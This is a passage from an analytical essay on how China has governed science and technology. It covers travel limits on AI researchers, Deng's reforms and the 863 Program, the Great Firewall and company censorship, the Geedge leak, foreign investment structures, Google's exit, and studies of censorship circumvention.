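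In September that system grew to cover the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who now needed approval even for short trips abroad, according to a Bloomberg report of the 28th cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from Taiwan's Newtalk. Those affected included founders of well-known start-ups. Bloomberg's sources expected the authorities to add more people over time, but it was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff faced the same rule. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), from Slovenia's Monitor, covers the same news and describes a need for permission, although its headline means "Top AI experts may not travel abroad". It adds that leading nuclear researchers at universities and institutes have faced similar limits for years.

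### What the limits protect and what they cost

Travel limits can keep a researcher from giving away secrets, taking a job with a foreign rival, or ending up in a foreign prison. Requiring relatives to get travel approval too probably helps most with keeping researchers from joining rivals, because a researcher on an approved trip is less likely to stay abroad if his wife and children are still in China.

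The benefit of refusing trips is hard to measure, since neither the government nor the companies have published a case in which a refusal stopped a leak. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so rivals can study them without meeting its engineers. Its training methods, plans and failed experiments remain secret, however, and a foreign laboratory could save months of work if an engineer mentioned in conversation which experiments had failed.

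Travel restrictions are likely to make recruitment harder. A few years ago, a Chinese researcher in California could take a job in Hangzhou and leave again if it went badly. Now she may need permission to visit her former colleagues, and her husband may need permission to visit his parents abroad. The strongest young scientists were already the most likely to refuse the Thousand Talents Plan, and they have the most alternatives. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

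China can bear this loss more easily than it could have in 1955, because so many of its AI researchers trained at home and can read foreign papers without travelling. They would still lose the informal exchanges through which scientists hear about results before publication and find collaborators. No one has yet measured how much those exchanges matter to Chinese AI companies.

Travel limits on AI researchers will probably help China more by keeping capable people in the country than by protecting what they know today, as long as good researchers remain willing to join laboratories that may not let them leave. The American treatment of Qian Xuesen suggests why. The United States held him until it judged that his secrets were stale, but he still built up China's missile institute, because China needed his judgement and his ability to train engineers more than it needed any particular American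 design. AI secrets go stale much faster than rocket designs did.

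## Giving decisions to experts: Deng's science reforms and the 863 Program

Exemption spares people from political demands, whereas delegation lets experts make decisions that officials used to make, such as which projects get money. The weapons scientists of the 1960s had some of both. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping extended delegation to much of civilian science.

### Scientists as workers

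In March 1978, 5,586 delegates met in Beijing for a national science conference, according to Our China Story's *China's National Science Conference held in Beijing*. Deng told them that scientists were part of the working class. Because the Party claimed to rule on behalf of the workers, this meant scientists were no longer potential class enemies. During the Cultural Revolution, radicals had called intellectuals the "ninth category", at the bottom of a list that began with landlords. By 1988 Deng wanted to raise them to first place.

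The Party had already tried some of Deng's reforms in the early 1960s, and they had lasted until 1966. A 1961 directive had promised scientists five days of the six-day week for research, and in 1962 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yi had called scientists workers. Deng (1978), in his *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*, promised them the same fraction again, at least five-sixths of their working time.

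Deng also changed what "red and expert" required. He argued that devoted work for socialist science was in a sense a sign of being red, and that only people who opposed the Party and socialism were "white". Scientists who did not oppose the Party no longer had to prove their conviction. Officials were to judge people with bad family backgrounds mainly by their own conduct.

The Party kept a committee in every research institute but changed its role. Directors would now run the institutes "under the leadership of the Party committees", which would set the political direction, approve plans and place staff, but leave scientists to judge papers, results and one another's competence. Deng offered to serve as the scientists' "director of support services". He wanted to assess the committees mainly by the research and trained people their institutes produced.

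### Clearing the victims' names

The Party also reopened old political cases. Hu Yaobang, who took over its Organization Department at the end of 1977, pushed officials to review the verdicts of 1957, and they overturned nearly all of them. Qian Weichang, the rocket scientist who had lost his post at Tsinghua, became president of a university in Shanghai in 1983. Clearing the names of those who had died still mattered to their children, who had inherited the stigma.

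The correction had limits. Rightists generally received no back pay for the lost years. In its 1981 resolution on Party history, the leadership maintained that the campaign had been necessary but had gone too far. It admitted that the wrong people had been punished, but did not concede that it was wrong to punish people for their opinions.

### The 1985 decision

Even after scientists were freed from persecution, factories rarely used their institutes' results. Ministries funded the institutes every year regardless of what they produced. Premier Zhao Ziyang complained that leaders gave researchers money by signing a slip of paper, according to Beijing Review (1985). The CIA's *China's Science and Technology Reforms* (1985) also lists interference by Party officials, unqualified managers and "lingering suspicion of intellectuals" among the obstacles.

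On 13 March 1985 the Central Committee issued a decision to change this. Institutes that developed technology would gradually lose their state operating funds and have to support themselves within three to five years by selling research, advice and inventions. Basic researchers would apply to new science foundations for funding, and other scientists would review their proposals. Institutes could decide their own plans, budgets, staffing and structure, although higher authorities would still appoint the directors. Project leaders could choose their teams, scientists could take second jobs, and individuals could set up research organisations.

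Peer review let scientists decide which research to support, but the cut in operating funds shifted some of that power to customers. Institutes that lived on contracts had to study what somebody would pay for, which might suit engineers but badly hurt theorists. The CIA's analysts therefore expected basic researchers to resist the cut.

The leaders also had to accept some results they disliked. Zhao described a Shanghai factory that had abandoned a difficult technical project because its four key technicians left for a smaller firm. He suggested a notice period of perhaps half a year, a wage ceiling and an income tax, but did not propose forbidding such moves. Under Mao, officials had assigned technicians to their jobs.

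The State Science and Technology Commission, a government body, drafted most of the decision, but the CIA noted that the decision needed the Party's endorsement partly because Party members had opposed earlier reforms. A week before its release, in *The Reform of the System For Managing Science and Technology*, Deng (1985) told officials not to hold talented people back just because they were not Party members.

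Eleven years later, China's State Council judged the reform a success, crediting it in the *Decision of the State Council Concerning the Deepening of the Reform* (1996) with breaking up a "single and closed" system of planning. Scientific output grew a great deal, but spending grew faster, and the productivity of China's research institutes relative to their funding and staff has fallen since the 1990s. This decline doesn't prove that the reform failed, because additional money often buys less when budgets grow quickly.

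### Four weapons scientists write to Deng

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with lasers and other advanced weapons. Japan, Europe and the Soviet Union also had large technology programmes. Four Chinese scientists feared that their country would fall too far behind to catch up. They were Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist; Wang Daheng, an optics specialist; and Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, who had worked on tracking and controlling satellites. China awarded all four a medal in 1999 for their work on its bomb and satellite programme.

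Their letter to Deng is dated 3 March 1986. Within two days he had written on it that the suggestion was very important and that Zhao should discuss it with experts and decide quickly, adding "Do not delay". An enlarged Politburo meeting approved the plan, and the government launched it in November, according to China Daily's *Programs origin began at symposium in Hebei*. The name 863 comes from the year and month of the letter.

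The programme covered seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Planners divided these into 15 themes, and later added telecommunications and marine technology. The initial budget was 10 billion yuan. The programme spent only about 11 billion yuan in its first fifteen years, or roughly 700 million a year, so accounts that treat the initial 10 billion as spending for 1986 alone, about 5 per cent of the state budget, can't be right.

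### How the committees chose projects

*China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy*, by Zhi and Pearson, who followed the programme for thirty years, gives the best account of how it worked. Before 1986, officials divided research money among all relevant ministries, then among each ministry's departments, and then among each department's units. Insiders called this "departmental cutting". Its main purpose was to keep money inside the ministries. One official recalled that they usually kept about 80 per cent of the budget for integrated circuit research, leaving 20 per cent for institutions in the rest of the country.

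Under rules issued in 1987, money for the 863 Program took a different route:

1. The finance ministry released it to a science steering committee under the cabinet.
2. The steering committee passed it to the chief scientist of a field, such as biotechnology.
3. A committee of scientists in that field chose the projects and oversaw a smaller group of scientists for each theme.
4. The scientists contracted directly with a laboratory, without asking the ministry that owned it.

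The committees controlled the technical choices and the money. Two administrative offices handled the routine work. Departments that had lost their share sometimes tried to influence the scientists through these offices, but failed.

The scientists still worked under a group led by the minister in charge of the science commission, and the leadership had already chosen the fields and themes. The scientists could decide which laser to build, for example, but not whether China should spend the money on rural clinics instead.

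Expert review can be biased in a small field, where the people best able to judge a proposal are often the applicant's friends, former students or rivals. By the end of the 863 Program, critics were accusing it of cronyism.

### How officials took the decisions back

The scientists' authority lasted only a few years in full.

| Period | Who controlled the money | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|
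| 1986–1991 | Scientists' committees | Chose projects and allocated funds |
| 1992–2000 | Committees for ordinary projects, officials for new "significant special projects" | Decided on ordinary projects, advised on special ones |
| 2001–2005 | Science ministry, with final approval by its leaders | Mostly advised |
| 2006–2014 | Science ministry, through a nine-step procedure | Advised from outside |

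The change began in 1991, when Deng called on the programme to "develop high technology, realize industrialization". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, the military race mattered less, and leaders wanted products. Officials at the science commission argued that they could meet this demand better than "ivory tower" scientists. They created 38 special projects under their own management, which took more than half the budget from 1994 to 2000. Ordinary projects got 35 per cent, and the officials held 15 per cent in reserve for anything the leadership might want later.

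In 2001 the programme received 15 billion yuan for five years, more than it had spent in the previous fifteen. By then the commission had become a full ministry, and every project needed approval at three levels of the ministry. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, instead describes an "expert responsibility system" in which panels still made technical decisions while the government's role grew. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a panel can decide how to design a chip after a ministry has decided whether to pay for one. A retired official told Zhi and Pearson that the ministry's attitude was "we invest, so we should decide". Xu Guanhua, the minister at the time, openly defended the government's increased control.

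Electric cars illustrate the later system. In 2007 Wan Gang became science minister and made them the programme's largest project, with 7.5 billion yuan spread over 432 organisations. He wanted vehicles to display at the 2008 Olympics. The ministry approved the demonstration project in under a month, while other projects could take more than 200 days. Wan did have relevant expertise, though, as an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, and he did not belong to the Party. China has since become the world's largest maker of electric cars, so the choice may have been a good one, even if later subsidies and private companies contributed more to that growth.

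Officials took over because the ministry wanted budgets and authority, and because they wanted to show their superiors that they were responding to each new slogan. Experts lose their independence this way under governments everywhere. Zhi and Pearson find no sign that the officials feared the scientists politically, but the fading foreign threat probably mattered too, since it removed the leaders' reason for keeping the ministries out.

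### What the programme achieved

By the official count, the program produced about 2,000 patents in its first fifteen years, or one for every 5.5 million yuan spent. The count is a poor measure of quality, because one patent may protect a new drug and another a trivial change to a valve. Officials later used patent counts as a target, which made them an even worse measure.

The programme's best-known products are the Loongson processors, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft. Tianhe-1A was the fastest computer in the world in November 2010. Shenzhou grew out of studies by the programme's space scientists, but a separate and much larger programme paid for most of the work. Loongson and Tianhe are poor evidence that delegation worked, because they date from after 2000, when the scientists had lost most of their authority and the budget had grown several times over.

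The 863 Program also had failures. It funded the computer scientist Chen Jin, who passed off a Motorola chip as his own Hanxin processor and was dismissed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2006. A panel of eminent engineers had praised the chip at its launch. The same year as the dismissal, Ma Songde (2006), a vice-minister in the ministry that ran the programme, reported in *马颂德副部长在“十五”863计划总结汇报会上的讲话* that the programme had completely fulfilled its tasks for 2001–2005.

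No evaluation compares 863 projects with similar ones that ministries funded in the old way, so the expert committees have not had a fair test. The strongest evidence in their favour is that the government copied them. By 2000, competition for funds had largely replaced the division of funds among departments in the central government's science programmes, and competition continued after the scientists lost their authority. The government folded 863 into a new national programme in 2016.

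### Weapons methods or markets?

The American political scientist Evan Feigenbaum argues in *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (1999) that the people who built China's bombs and missiles remade its technology policy in the 1980s. His later book, *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003), opens with Qian Xuesen telling colleagues in 1987 to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". In his view, the 863 Program brought the weapons scientists' habits into civilian technology by picking a few strategic fields, putting experts in charge, bypassing the ministries and reporting directly to top leaders.

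The people involved fit his account well. Weapons scientists proposed the programme because an American weapons plan alarmed them, and the military managed the space and laser fields. Song Jian, who headed the science commission, had come from the ministry that built missiles and satellites.

Zhi and Pearson put more weight on merit and competition. They see 863 as an attempt to build a modern bureaucracy with clear rules inside one that usually ran on bargaining and hints from superiors. Zhi and Zhao (2015), in *National R&D Programs and Innovation in Catching-up Country*, place the program within the broader move away from ministry-based funding after 1985.

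These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the weapons scientists also had a good deal of autonomy. The main difference is that the leadership had ordered scientists to join the weapons programme, whereas the 863 committees offered contracts that laboratories could turn down. Feigenbaum better explains why the 863 Program began and why Deng approved it so quickly. Markets explain more of what happened after 1992, when officials wanted goods to sell and the weapons scientists' model no longer suited them.

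### The political limits

In *Uphold the Four Cardinal Principles*, Deng (1979) set the limits on debate a year after the science conference. Nobody was to challenge the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Party, or Marxism–Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. The day before he spoke, police had arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a wall poster calling for democracy.

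In October 1983, in a speech printed in *Deng Xiaoping Selected Works*, Deng attacked "spiritual pollution", meaning foreign and liberal ideas that he thought were corrupting the Party and the young. The campaign that followed mainly targeted writers and Marxist theorists, though some local officials also targeted long hair and Western clothes. Hu and Zhao worried that the campaign would scare off investors and disrupt the reforms, and it faded within months.

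The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi tested the limits more seriously. The Party had expelled him during the campaigns of the late 1950s and readmitted him in 1978. In the early 1970s, radicals attacked his work on the Big Bang because they believed Marxism required an infinite universe. By 1984 he was vice president of the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei. He toured other universities, telling students that democracy was a right, not a gift from their leaders. In December 1986, students in Hefei protested over the choice of candidates in a local election, and the protests spread to Shanghai and Beijing.

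Deng had read Fang's speeches and wanted him out of the Party, which expelled him again in January 1987 and removed him from the university's leadership. Hu Yaobang, by then general secretary, lost his post that month, partly because Deng thought him too soft on critics like Fang. Fang moved to an observatory in Beijing and continued his work in cosmology instead of being sent to a labour camp. The Party had punished him for what he told students about it, and no longer objected to his scientific views.

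### What changed in 1989

In January 1989 Fang wrote to Deng asking him to free Wei and other political prisoners. After the army cleared Tiananmen Square that June, Fang took refuge in the American embassy, where he stayed for about a year before the government let him leave China.

Universities suffered most. New students at Peking University had to spend a year at a military academy before starting their courses, a rule that lasted until the intake of 1992. The Party also ended an experiment in which some university presidents ran their institutions without taking orders from the Party committee. The leadership saw students as a danger but did not see the scientists on the 863 committees that way, and those committees kept their authority.

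Tens of thousands of Chinese students were abroad, and many now had good reason to stay. An American law of 1992 let about 54,000 Chinese citizens become permanent residents. China at first required many graduates to work for several years before they could go abroad at their own expense. Then, in early 1992, Deng said that students overseas could come home whatever their political attitudes had been. That October, the Party's congress report again counted intellectuals as part of the working class (reprinted in Beijing Review, 2011).

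### Was it a loosening?

Deng's reforms were an enormous change from 1968, when a foreign degree could get a chemist killed. But they mostly restored what had been promised in 1956 and 1961, though this time it lasted much longer. The reforms gave scientists no rights that they could enforce against the Party.

The Party gave up most of its control of ideas within the natural sciences, and has not seriously tried to take it back. It gave up some control of people by letting scientists change jobs, take second jobs and study abroad. It kept its power over appointments and could still end a scientist's career, as Fang found. It gave up almost no control over political ideas or independent political organisation.

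The Party's riskiest concession was letting researchers run their own organisations and make money. From 1984, researchers from the Academy of Sciences started companies in Zhongguancun, a district of Beijing. Wan Runnan, the head of one of these companies, a word processor seller called Stone, supported the protesters in 1989 and fled to France after the crackdown. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, rulers lose power this way, when a new technology enriches people who then spend the money on politics.

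Yet the Party let Stone continue under other managers and did not close the rest of the district. Legend, which eleven researchers from the Academy had founded in 1984, became Lenovo, now the world's largest maker of personal computers. The 863 committees posed no political threat, but they lost their authority because they were spending the state's money and a ministry could rewrite their rules. The companies, by contrast, earned money from customers, and the government had come to need the jobs and exports they provided.

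## Filtering a technology while promoting it: the internet

China's first full internet connection came from Zhongguancun, the Beijing district where Academy researchers had started their companies. A network has little value unless millions of people use it, so the Party could not lock the internet away as it could a warhead. The leadership therefore promoted the internet and built controls into it at almost the same time.

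### The first connections

In 1989 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two universities began a project to link their computers in Zhongguancun, with help from the World Bank. They did not join the wider internet until 1994, and the reluctance came from the American government, not the Chinese one. In 1992 an official of the US National Science Foundation, which ran a central part of the network, told the Chinese engineer Qian Hualin that there were political obstacles because so many American government bodies were connected to it. Hu Qiheng, a vice president of the Academy, took the request to Washington in April 1994. Hu (2009) recalls that engineers had by then spent two weeks testing the link, but non-technical obstacles remained. The Foundation agreed, and on 20 April a 64-kilobit-per-second line leased from the American company Sprint opened. China became the 77th country with full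 access, according to the Academy's *China's First Internet Connection* (2024).

Senior leaders were already funding networks of their own. In March 1993 the vice premier, Zhu Rongji, proposed the Golden Bridge, a national network for economic information, and that August the premier, Li Peng, gave it $3 million from his reserve fund. Related projects covered customs and payment cards. China Telecom began selling internet access to the public in 1995, when China had just over 6,000 users and the United States had about 20 million, according to the South China Morning Post.

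A year later, in February 1996, the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered every network with a foreign connection to use international lines provided by the telecommunications ministry, and forbade anyone to set up another route. At the time China had four major networks and about thirty access providers. In December 1997 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued a list of forbidden content and made providers help enforce it. From 1998 the ministry planned a project to connect police databases and monitor the network. Its name, the Golden Shield, followed the pattern of the economic projects' names.

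The Great Firewall grew out of more than one decision. The nickname dates from 1997, when the Australian scholar Geremie Barmé used it in print. Officials were blocking foreign sites well before the Golden Shield began operating in 2003, though many accounts treat the firewall as part of that project. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, calls the Great Firewall an umbrella term for several systems, with different teams for research, operations and hardware.

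### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

On 8 March 2000 President Bill Clinton asked Congress to make normal trade with China permanent. He told an audience in Washington that China had been trying to crack down on the internet, and he wished it luck. The audience laughed when he said this was "sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall."

Clinton (2000) gave his reasons for the joke in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and under the trade agreement China would drop its tariffs on information technology by 2005, which would make computers cheaper. People were also leaving the state firms that had employed them, housed them and run their children's schools, so the government would have fewer ways to control their lives. He concluded that economic innovation and political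 empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

The technology also seemed to support his view. Engineers had designed the internet so that data could take another route if one failed. In the late 1990s, China had dozens of access providers, each blocking sites from its own list as well as the government's.

Clinton had a reason to overstate the trade agreement's political effects because he was promoting it, but he described the Party's position well. He said its leaders knew that opening the economy might bring unemployment, unrest and demands for freedom, but had judged that a failing economy would be even more dangerous. He wrongly assumed that they had to accept almost all of the internet. Data could take many routes inside China, but almost all of it had to leave the country through state-owned equipment.

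### Filtering at the border

Five state-owned companies carry China's internet traffic and run its international gateways, the points where its networks meet foreign ones. China has few gateways for a country of its size and technical level. A 2018 study found that two companies controlled more than 90 per cent of the paths in and out. Jessica Batke, an editor at the online magazine ChinaFile, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, cite the study in *III. Network-Level Censorship*, which relies largely on experiments by researchers outside China. These researchers could test the filtering system from abroad because it mostly treats traffic the same way in both directions.

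Censors have several kinds of filter and can interfere at every stage of a request for a foreign web page. The user's computer first turns the site's name into a numerical address. It then sends small packets of data to that address and asks for a particular page.

| Method | How it works | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking by address | Gateways hold false information that an address is unreachable, so routers discard the request | Nearly 40,000 of the world's million most popular sites, in 2019 |
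| Blocking by domain name | Equipment near the border answers the lookup with a wrong address | About 1 million of 600 million names tested |
| Blocking by keyword | Equipment reads the name of the requested site and, if it finds a banned term, tells both computers to disconnect | About 2.4 million of 600 million names tested, each month in 2022 and 2023 |

Each method has its own central list, and the lists only partly overlap. Address blocking is the oldest method, and it is also the cheapest because it needs no special hardware. The other two date from the early 2000s.

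The engineers took care not to slow down trade. In most cases their equipment copies the packets and inspects the copies while the originals continue abroad. If it finds something forbidden, it sends a false reply, which reaches the user before the real one because it comes from inside China. After a keyword match, the equipment keeps breaking connections between the same two computers for a minute or two, which probably discourages people from trying again. The censors also used to search the text of web pages and emails, but they seem to have stopped because it was slow and often failed.

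Encryption has tested how much inconvenience the government will accept. Many websites began encrypting their traffic in the 2010s, and a 2017 study found no sign that China was filtering that traffic. By 2019 the censors had installed equipment that read the site's name, which computers still sent unencrypted. Engineers abroad then devised a way to hide the name too, and from mid-2020 China blocked every connection that used it. Earlier, the censors had let through most of what they couldn't read. Batke and Edelson think a complete ban was possible this time because hardly anyone had adopted the new method, so blocking it did little economic harm.

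Foreign web pages can load slowly in China for reasons other than censorship. Researchers found in 2020 that traffic entering the country slows at the gateways, but the inspection equipment did not seem to be the cause. The government may want to discourage people from using foreign services, or the state telecom companies may want foreign firms to pay for faster lines.

### Making companies censor their users

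ChinaFile's *The Locknet* (2025) points out that much of what people in China read and write online never crosses the border, so it never passes through the Great Firewall. The government leaves most of the censorship of this domestic content to companies.

Anyone who runs a public website has to register with the government as a content provider. Regulations from 2000 list what providers may not carry, and the list has changed little since. It covers threats to national security, damage to the nation's honour, and rumours that disturb social order, along with pornography and gambling. The Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator since 2014, issued rules in 2020 that also require platforms to inspect posts in real time. If a company fails to do so, the government can fine it, suspend its services or close it. In one extreme case, described in Batke and Edelson's *I. Meatspace*,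 a court sentenced the head of a video-streaming company to 42 months in prison because too much pornography circulated on its service.

Regulators rarely explain in advance what a phrase such as "endangering national security" covers. A company may lose its licence for leaving up the wrong post but only annoys one user by deleting a harmless one, so it is safer to delete too much. Companies also pay the moderators, and each writes its own list of banned words. Researchers who have reconstructed these lists find dissidents' names, rude nicknames for leaders, references to protests and many pornographic terms. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit deletions, because people leave a platform where they can't say anything interesting.

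Officials below the national level have much less power over platforms than outsiders tend to assume. Sociologists at the University of Macau found in 2022 that local censorship offices had to use the same "report" button as ordinary users. Their staff used it to report things like jokes about a new mayor's clothes, which neither the national regulator nor the platforms cared about.

Individuals also bear some of the liability. Whoever starts a chat group is responsible for what its members post. Users must register under their real names, a rule that companies and the press at times resisted in the 2000s and early 2010s. Since July 2025 the state has offered a single online identity that works across services. Enforcement is uneven. Most people who repost a forbidden joke hear nothing about it, but the police summon some of them for a talk. In 2024 the police began questioning people who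 had only followed a certain account on X.

The authorities do not hide this. In 2006 the internet police in Shenzhen introduced two cartoon mascots, Jingjing and Chacha, whose names together make the Chinese word for police. Edelson, in *Notes on China from a Computer Scientist*, describes them as a reminder to users that they were being watched, meant to make them censor themselves.

### What the Geedge documents add

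On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from two organisations that help build the Great Firewall appeared online. One was Geedge Networks, a private company founded in 2018, whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known in the Chinese press as the father of the firewall. The other was MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the institution that won China its internet connection in 1994. MESA supplied much of Geedge's staff, including its chief technology officer.

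Geedge's main product is a gateway that telecoms companies install to scan, filter or block traffic. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes software that runs on top of the gateway and lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that can carry traffic past the filters. Geedge has sold its system to the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

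Inside China, Geedge has worked for at least three provinces. Its Jiangsu project concerned online fraud. The files contain little about its Fujian project but much more about Xinjiang, the western region where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), a project that began there in 2022 tests software that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and the sites they visit. The software can alert officials when a chosen person changes SIM cards or makes an international call, and it can track the locations of a group's members to detect unusual gatherings. According to minutes quoted in The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025), participants at a July 2024 meeting in Urumqi, the regional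 capital, called the effort to stop people bypassing the firewall a "long-term struggle".

Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes these provincial systems as independent of the national one. If so, some filtering has moved from the border to the provinces, after years in which the government centralised it.

The files are better evidence of what Geedge can build than of how officials routinely use its products, because a feature described in a manual may never have worked outside a test. Tong and Cai also found no explicit state orders in the files, although they regard the line between the laboratory and the company as largely bureaucratic.

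Still, the Xinjiang project shows that the system now does much more than block web pages. Software that reports unusual gatherings makes unrest easier to locate, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson argue that new technology can make it harder. Such software gives a ruler control over organisations, which a list of banned websites does not.

### Foreign money through an unwritten exception

Building an internet industry took capital that Chinese state banks would not lend to start-ups. Foreign investors were willing, but Chinese rules barred or restricted foreign ownership of companies with internet licences. Lawyers found a way around this, which the web portal Sina used when it listed on New York's Nasdaq exchange in 2000:

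1. Chinese citizens, usually the founders, own a company in China that holds the licences.
2. The founders set up a holding company offshore, often in the Cayman Islands, and foreigners buy its shares.
3. A Chinese subsidiary of the holding company signs contracts with the licensed company that entitle it to the profits and let it direct the business.

Foreign shareholders therefore own a company with a contractual claim on the Chinese business, rather than the business itself. Accountants call the licensed company a "variable interest entity". Japan's SoftBank invested $20 million in Alibaba in 2000, and the South African media group Naspers bought nearly half of Tencent for about $32 million in 2001. The search company Baidu listed on Nasdaq in 2005.

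For two decades the government neither clearly approved these structures nor banned them. In 2023 the securities regulator began requiring companies that use them to file with it before listing abroad, which came close to recognising them. The long ambiguity suited the Party because foreigners funded the industry while Chinese citizens, whom the Party could pressure, held the licences. It also gave founders another reason to cooperate with officials, who might rule that the structure their whole company depended on was illegal.

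Investors in Chinese internet companies bore risks from both ownership rules and censorship. In 2011 it emerged that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had moved the company's payment business, Alipay, into a company he controlled, saying that new licensing rules required Chinese ownership. Yahoo, which owned about two-fifths of Alibaba, said it had learned of the transfer only afterwards. In a 2020 filing with the American securities regulator, a Chinese video service warned that the government might close its platform "irrespective of our efforts to control the content".

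### Google's exit

Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, in 2006 and agreed to censor it. It told users when it had removed results. A former Baidu executive later said that officials hated these notices but thought Google too valuable to expel. Chinese search engines began to display notices of their own.

The arrangement lasted four years. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it, that someone had been breaking into the accounts of human rights activists, and that it would stop censoring its results. *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) describes what followed. On 23 March Google began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. A week later the government blocked that site, and on 30 June Google stopped redirecting people to it. Other services, such as maps, remained available for some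 years, but on 1 June 2014 the government blocked everything Google still offered.

So Google gave up its censored site by choice, while the government closed the uncensored alternative. It had already blocked YouTube, Twitter and Facebook in 2009. The government never again needed a foreign internet company as much as it had needed Google in 2006, because Chinese firms could provide similar services. In 2018, leaked documents showed that Google was planning another censored search engine for China.

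### Did protection make the industry?

ITIF, an American think tank that favours stronger action against foreign trade barriers, estimates that Google lost $32.5 billion in Chinese search revenue between 2013 and 2019. On this view, the firewall worked like a tariff, and Chinese companies grew rich because it protected them from foreign competition. The estimate depends on how much of the market Google would otherwise have won, which nobody can know.

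Baidu already led Google at the end of 2009, with about 58 per cent of Chinese searches to Google's 40 per cent, by the figures Hussinger and Palladini use. VoxChina's *Panda Games* puts the lead at 63 per cent to about a third. But the competition had not been fair, because before 2006 Google had served China from abroad, and its site was slow and sometimes unreachable. Until it left, Google had been gaining on Baidu.

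Online shopping offers better evidence for the role of domestic competition. The government did not block eBay, which had bought China's leading auction site by 2003. Alibaba's Taobao charged sellers nothing, understood Chinese buyers better, and beat eBay within about three years. Amazon and Uber also operated legally in China and lost to local companies. Chinese firms competed at least as hard with one another. Thousands of group-discount sites opened around 2010, and the few that survived, such as Meituan, were very good at operating on thin margins.

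Protection probably mattered most in social networks and video, where people go wherever their friends or favourite performers already are. A newcomer would have struggled if Facebook and YouTube had been free to operate in China. The ban ensured that the winners would be Chinese, but fierce competition among Chinese firms determined which of them won and made many of them good. Where the ban left one company dominant, users could suffer. In a national survey in 2011, after Google had left, 44 per cent of respondents complained about rubbish in Baidu's search results.

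Protecting Chinese firms doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the bans. The government blocked YouTube after footage of police beating Tibetans appeared there, and Facebook after deadly riots in Urumqi. But each ban also moved users to Chinese firms that the Party could license, inspect and punish, so helping these firms strengthened the Party's control of public information.

### Inconvenience as censorship

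Anyone in China with a few dollars a month and some patience has usually been able to get past the firewall. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at UC San Diego, argues in her book *Censored* (2018) that such gaps do the system little harm. Much Chinese censorship works through what she calls friction, which makes information slower, more expensive or more difficult to reach. People who badly want to read a foreign newspaper put up with this, while the rest read something else and may never notice that censorship influenced their choice. Officials put most of the pressure on companies, so ordinary people also have less to resent than they would under open threats.

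By one 2010 estimate, only about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought tools to bypass the filters. The government could disrupt these tools more thoroughly than it does, and has cut off some of the cheaper ones around the legislature's annual meeting in March. It has probably tolerated others because businesses need them.

Friction fails as a form of censorship when it interrupts a habit. In September 2014 the government suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people in China used to share ordinary photographs. William Hobbs and Roberts found that demand for tools to get around the block jumped, and that many new users of these tools then visited other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time.

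Chen and Yang's (2019) experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* is the best test of how much people want to read what the firewall blocks. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave about two-thirds of a group of university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship for 18 months. The whole group numbered 1,800 according to their drafts, but about 1,400 according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. For the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and small payments for answering quizzes on their contents. The researchers could see which foreign sites the students with the tools visited.

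Nearly half of the students who got the tools without encouragement never used them, and fewer than 5 per cent of all the students in this group used them to read foreign news. Students who were also encouraged went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to spending 5.6 minutes a week on it, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free access ended, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to continue it.

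Reading foreign news changed students' opinions. Those who had begun to read it knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about the economy. They trusted the government 21 per cent less than students without access did, and were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Across all the measures, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a noticeable but modest shift. Chen and Yang found no change in direct political action such as protest.

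The news also spread little between students. If a student who read foreign sites knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used these results in a simple model and estimate that the censorship would survive even if many more students had access. They estimate that it would fail if every student also received the encouragement, because enough of them would then read and discuss the news to inform the whole student body.

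Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news to them. They doubt that fear had kept the students away from it, since a small, temporary incentive had a lasting effect. That inference is reasonable, but an invitation from researchers, one of them a professor at Peking University, may have made the reading feel safer as well as more interesting. The students were young and educated, and there were too few of them for the government to react to. Older or rural people might care less about foreign news or react to it more strongly.

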